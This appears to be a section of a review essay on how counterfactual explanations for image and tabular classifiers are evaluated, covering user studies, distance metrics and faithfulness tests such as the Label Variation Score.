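A survey cited in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) found that only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations included any user evaluation, and only about 7% tested competing methods on users. In most of these user evaluations, people rated machine-generated explanations. Delaney and colleagues instead asked people to make counterfactuals and compared them with the output of four methods.

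The researchers trained networks on MNIST and on QuickDraw, a collection of simple drawings, and selected images that the networks had misclassified. A participant might see a handwritten five and learn that the network had labelled it a three. The task was to edit the image so that the network would label it a five. The editing tool had a pen, an eraser and a button to start again.

Forty-two people took part in the MNIST study. One group had to help the program get the label right, while another had to make the smallest changes necessary. Delaney and colleagues included the second instruction, which matches the Wachter objective, to check whether it would make people edit differently. The QuickDraw study was a pilot with five people.

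Delaney and colleagues compared counterfactuals made by people with those that the Wachter search, CEM, REVISE and the prototype method produced for the same images. They measured each counterfactual's $L_1$ and $L_2$ distance from the query, its fit to the data by several measures, and its similarity to typical members of the target class. They found that people made larger, meaningful changes rather than minimal edits, and that these changes brought the image closer to a typical example of the correct class.

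The finding counts against using the smallest pixel change as a model of human explanation, but the task may have encouraged large edits. A pen and an eraser suit adding and removing strokes, so participants couldn't easily have made the faint changes that a gradient search makes. They also couldn't see the network's decision boundary, so they didn't know how much change was enough and had good reason to overshoot.

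The target was also the image's true class. Making a badly written five look more like a five naturally leads towards a typical five. People might stop sooner when turning a clear five into a three, which is a different task. Someone who draws a large change also wouldn't necessarily find a large change most useful in a machine's explanation.

### Ratings and preferences

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether standard scores predict people's ratings. They used three tabular datasets on mushrooms (edible or poisonous), obesity levels and heart disease. They generated counterfactuals for a classifier on each dataset with the prototype method, then selected 85 that covered a wide range of scores.

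Liedeker and colleagues recruited 167 people online. Each person rated 12 counterfactuals, and each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The questions asked whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers to all five were closely correlated, so the researchers also averaged them into a combined score.

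They compared the ratings with seven metrics:

- the number of changed columns;
- the $L_1$ distance from the query;
- the distance to the nearest training records;
- how independent the changed columns are of one another, which they call diversity;
- the product of two classifiers' probabilities for the target class;
- the *trust score*, which divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class;
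- the share of the model's most important columns that changed.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating. The correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. All the other correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

The results differed by dataset. For mushrooms, several metrics correlated negatively with satisfaction, level of detail and the combined rating, with coefficients from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, diversity, the trust score and the share of important columns correlated positively with several ratings, with coefficients up to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. Opposite correlations can cancel when datasets are combined, so the weak overall figures don't show that the metrics are uninformative within each dataset.

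Liedeker and colleagues conclude from the mushroom data that people preferred fewer and smaller changes, but the direction of the correlations behind this conclusion is less certain than their strength. The questionnaire coded "definitely yes" as 1 and "definitely no" as 4, and they don't report reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, a negative correlation means that people preferred larger changes. The published averages appear to use the original scale, because understandability has the lowest average (1.87) in a study designed to be easy to follow. A preference for larger changes would also fit the written reasons in the survey by Williams and colleagues.

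Combining metrics didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of prediction model and tested each on counterfactuals it hadn't seen. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average rating. The mean $R^2$ was −1.25 for linear models and −0.47 for random forests, the best kind. In the heart-disease example they examine in detail, the best combination used three metrics and reached 0.33, but that score is likely to be partly due to luck because it is the highest of 127 attempts.

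With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.5, and weaker correlations could easily go undetected. For the 25 heart-disease counterfactuals, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.4 to 0.4. The results still make it unlikely that any of these metrics could replace human ratings on all three tables, since that would require a strong correlation on each one.

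The results may not carry over to images, where people can't read a change column by column. All the counterfactuals also came from one method, which is designed to keep them close to the query and to typical members of the target class. If they differ little in these respects, distance can't explain much of the variation in ratings. A mixture of methods, including some that make large or implausible changes, might produce stronger correlations.

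Individual participants also agreed little with one another, which limits any score that is the same for everyone. A user study from 2025 used personal weights instead, and the resulting proximity score predicted which counterfactual a person preferred with 84.37% accuracy. Distance may predict preferences quite well once it reflects what each person considers a large change. But personal weights can also reflect things other than similarity, such as how hard someone would find it to change their job, so the result doesn't support any particular fixed distance.

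### Similarity, usefulness and faithfulness

A distance can match human judgements of similarity and still poorly predict which explanations help people. LPIPS is based on judgements of similarity, whereas Liedeker and colleagues asked about satisfaction and understanding. Neither kind of judgement shows whether a counterfactual is *faithful*, meaning that it changes what the explained model relies on.

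Suppose a smile classifier relies only on a copyright tag in the corner of the image. One counterfactual removes the tag and leaves the face alone. Another makes the mouth serious and happens to blur the tag. The first is more similar to the query and faithfully shows the classifier's fault. Many people would probably find the second more satisfying because mouths are related to smiling, but it would mislead them about what the classifier relies on. With the gender-biased smile classifier described earlier, the more similar counterfactual would be the less faithful one.

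What people learn from an explanation can also differ from how they rate it. Delaney and colleagues describe a study of a simulated app that advised people with diabetes about insulin. Counterfactual explanations didn't improve participants' knowledge, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. Some evidence does support closeness, though. Liedeker and colleagues cite an experiment by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) in which, according to its title, people learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones "in an abstract setting".

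To test faithfulness, researchers need to know what the explained model relies on. FakeMNIST comes close, because only the ten corner pixels carry information about the label, so an accurate classifier has to use them. Hvilshøj and colleagues measured what each method changed with the Label Variation Score. For each kind of label, a separate classifier predicts the label of both the query and the counterfactual, and the score is the average difference between its two predictions. (They measure this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

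The invertible network changed the predicted corner label and scored zero for the digit, as a faithful method should. The Wachter search and the prototype method had a smaller effect on the corner label and also altered the digit. The invertible network also had the best pixel distance, FID and oracle score, so these scores agreed with the known answer. But pixel distance ranked it last on ordinary digits and on faces.

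Hvilshøj and colleagues also applied the Label Variation Score to portraits in which the methods added or removed makeup. The invertible network's changes strongly affected predictions for makeup, lipstick and attractiveness, but had little effect on those for smiling and high cheekbones. This suggests that the changes were specific. But lipstick usually comes with makeup, so the score can't show whether the lipstick changed because the model being explained uses it or because the generator learned to draw the two together.
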